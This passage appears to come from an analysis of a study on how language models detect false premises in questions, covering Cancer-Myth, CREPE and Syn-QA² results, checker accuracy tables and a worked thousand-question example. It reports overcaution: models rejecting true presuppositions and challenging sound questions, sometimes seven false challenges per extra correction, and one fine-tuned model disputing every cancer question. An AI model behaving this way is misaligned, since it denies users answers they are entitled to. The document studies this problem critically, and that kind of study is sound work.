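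The overall score overstates how well direct answering works. The scale for sound questions measures only whether the response challenges the question, so a factually wrong answer can still earn a 5. A model that never challenged anything would score 5 on every sound question and 1 on every false-premise one, or 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 5 = 4.48 overall. That is higher than all but two of the methods in the table. The study provides good evidence about false challenges, but less about how well the models answered.

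### What happened to the trained and altered models

The fine-tuning results show how much the choice of training questions with sound premises matters. Training for Cancer-Myth raised the share of false premises that Qwen2.5 7B corrected without documents from 1% to 89%, but the model also challenged all 100 sound questions. The false-premise questions in the training set were about cancer, while the sound ones came from ARC-DA, because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its own sound questions. A model could therefore do perfectly in training by disputing every question about cancer and accepting the rest.

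CREPE takes both its false-premise questions and its sound ones from the same forum, which removes this shortcut. The training didn't help there. After it, the model corrected 19% of false premises, down from 24%, and got full marks on 92% of sound questions, down from 97%.

FAITH scored about the same as direct answering. This isn't a strong test of the method, because Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested newer models but disabled the heads reported for the film questions in the original Llama 2 experiments. Yuan and colleagues had shown that the heads carry over from one set of questions to another within the same model, but a head in the same position in a different model may do something else.

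### Why true premises fail the check

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen looked for the source of the false challenges by giving the models correctly extracted presuppositions and asking whether each one was true or false. The table shows the percentage that the models judged correctly.

| Checker | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, true | Syn-QA², false | Syn-QA², true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93 | 32.8 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
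| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96 | 31.0 | 93.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search and reasoning | 98 | 20.7 | 93.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 97 | 22.4 | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94 | 42.2 | 95.0 | 44.3 |

Llama without documents isn't far from a program that calls every presupposition false.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen conclude that the models reject presuppositions they can't verify. The prompt probably contributes, since it allows only "true" or "false" as an answer, and a model that finds no evidence either way seems to answer "false". MiniCheck, which also has no label for missing evidence, accepted only about one in ten of the true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth. A third label, like VeriScore's label for inconclusive claims, would avoid forcing a true-or-false answer.

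Some of the Cancer-Myth presuppositions may also be unfair tests. In one question with no false premise, a man says that his pregnant wife has breast cancer and that her oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy. The researchers extracted the presupposition that doctors recommend this as part of breast cancer treatment. A checker that sees only that statement, without the patient's story, could reasonably reject it as a general rule. The 31% may therefore understate Gemini's knowledge of cancer. But Syn-QA² uses simple statements based on Wikidata, and Gemini still rejected almost a quarter of the true ones.

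Reasoning made Gemini more likely to reject presuppositions, including true ones. When Gemini used web search on Cancer-Myth, reasoning raised its accuracy on false presuppositions by 2 points but lowered its accuracy on true ones by 10 points.

### A thousand questions

These errors are more serious because false premises are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, of which 130 are false and 870 are true. Suppose also that it challenges every presupposition that Gemini with web search rejects, and that Gemini makes errors at the same rate as in the tests.

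| Error rates from | False premises challenged | True premises challenged | Total challenges | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 125 of 130 | 600 of 870 | 725 | 17% |
| Syn-QA² | 122 of 130 | 206 of 870 | 328 | 37% |

In the first row, the checker challenges about 125 of the 130 questions with a false premise (130 × 0.96) and about 600 of the 870 sound questions (870 × 0.69). So only about 125 of the 725 challenges are justified.

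Assuming one presupposition per question favors the method. GPT-4 extracted 395 presuppositions from 150 questions in the PreWoMe test, or 2.6 per question. If a sound question has three presuppositions, and each has an independent 76.3% chance of passing, all three pass 0.763³ = 44% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the errors probably aren't independent. A checker that does poorly on a subject will tend to reject several presuppositions about it.

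A model doesn't always challenge a question after rejecting one of its presuppositions. When Gemini ran the whole procedure on Cancer-Myth with web search, it corrected 67% of the false premises and challenged 37% of the sound questions, both well below the rates for the checking step alone. At these rates, the 1,000 questions would lead to 87 corrections and 322 false challenges, so 21% of the challenges would be justified.

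Gemini answering directly with web search would correct 39 false premises and wrongly challenge none of the sound questions. Checking the premises would therefore correct 48 more false premises but wrongly challenge 322 sound questions, or almost seven for each extra correction.

### When the extra challenges are worth it

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen acknowledge that false premises may be more common in medicine and law, because the people asking often lack the relevant knowledge. If 25% of questions had a false premise, 57% of the checker's challenges would be justified at its Syn-QA² error rates, and 32% at its Cancer-Myth error rates. The complete procedure would then make three false challenges on Cancer-Myth for each extra correction, down from almost seven.

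The errors also differ in how much harm they do, which the overall score doesn't measure. Qin and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether penicillin is safe for treating the symptoms of a shellfish allergy. An answer that accepts the premise could delay life-saving treatment, while an unnecessary remark about a film's release date is only annoying. If accepting a false premise did seven times as much harm as a false challenge, Gemini's checks on Cancer-Myth would prevent about as much harm as they caused, even if only 13% of questions had false premises. A ratio that high seems plausible for some medical questions. But false challenges can do harm in medicine too, for example by making a patient doubt a treatment that a doctor was right to recommend.

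Better evidence can also reduce how often a checker rejects true premises. If 13% of questions have a false premise and a checker detects 95% of those, it can reject at most 14% of true premises for at least half of its challenges to be justified. Gemini's best result on Syn-QA² was a 24% rejection rate. Qin and colleagues came much closer to the 14% limit on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences. With retrieved text, their method detected 94.1% of false claims and rejected 16.3% of true ones, so about 46% of its challenges would be justified. On KG-FPQ, where the method could use a knowledge graph, 94% of its challenges would be justified. Both tests used claims or yes/no questions, which are easier to look up than an assumption inside a patient's story.

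More evidence doesn't always help. Four retrieved passages nearly doubled the share of true presuppositions that Llama accepted, but giving it every available passage lowered that share to 16.4% on Cancer-Myth and 12.7% on Syn-QA², below its share with no documents. Web search hardly changed Gemini 3 Flash's results on either benchmark compared with relying on its own memory. Gemini 3 Flash was the only large commercial model in the study, so a stronger model might do better.

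A system could also check only the questions that look suspicious. Wagner's probe gave the model an instruction to challenge the premise on those questions alone, which reduced false challenges but left many false premises uncorrected.

If a system refuses to answer until the user fixes the question, the user gets no answer whenever the system wrongly challenges a true premise. When it can't confirm that Roberts dissented, it could instead say so in one sentence and then explain the reasons in his opinion. The user would still get the answer, only a few seconds later. This approach is riskier for the Ginsburg question, because the user might remember a made-up reason better than the warning before it. It therefore suits only premises that the system has failed to confirm, not those it has found to be false.
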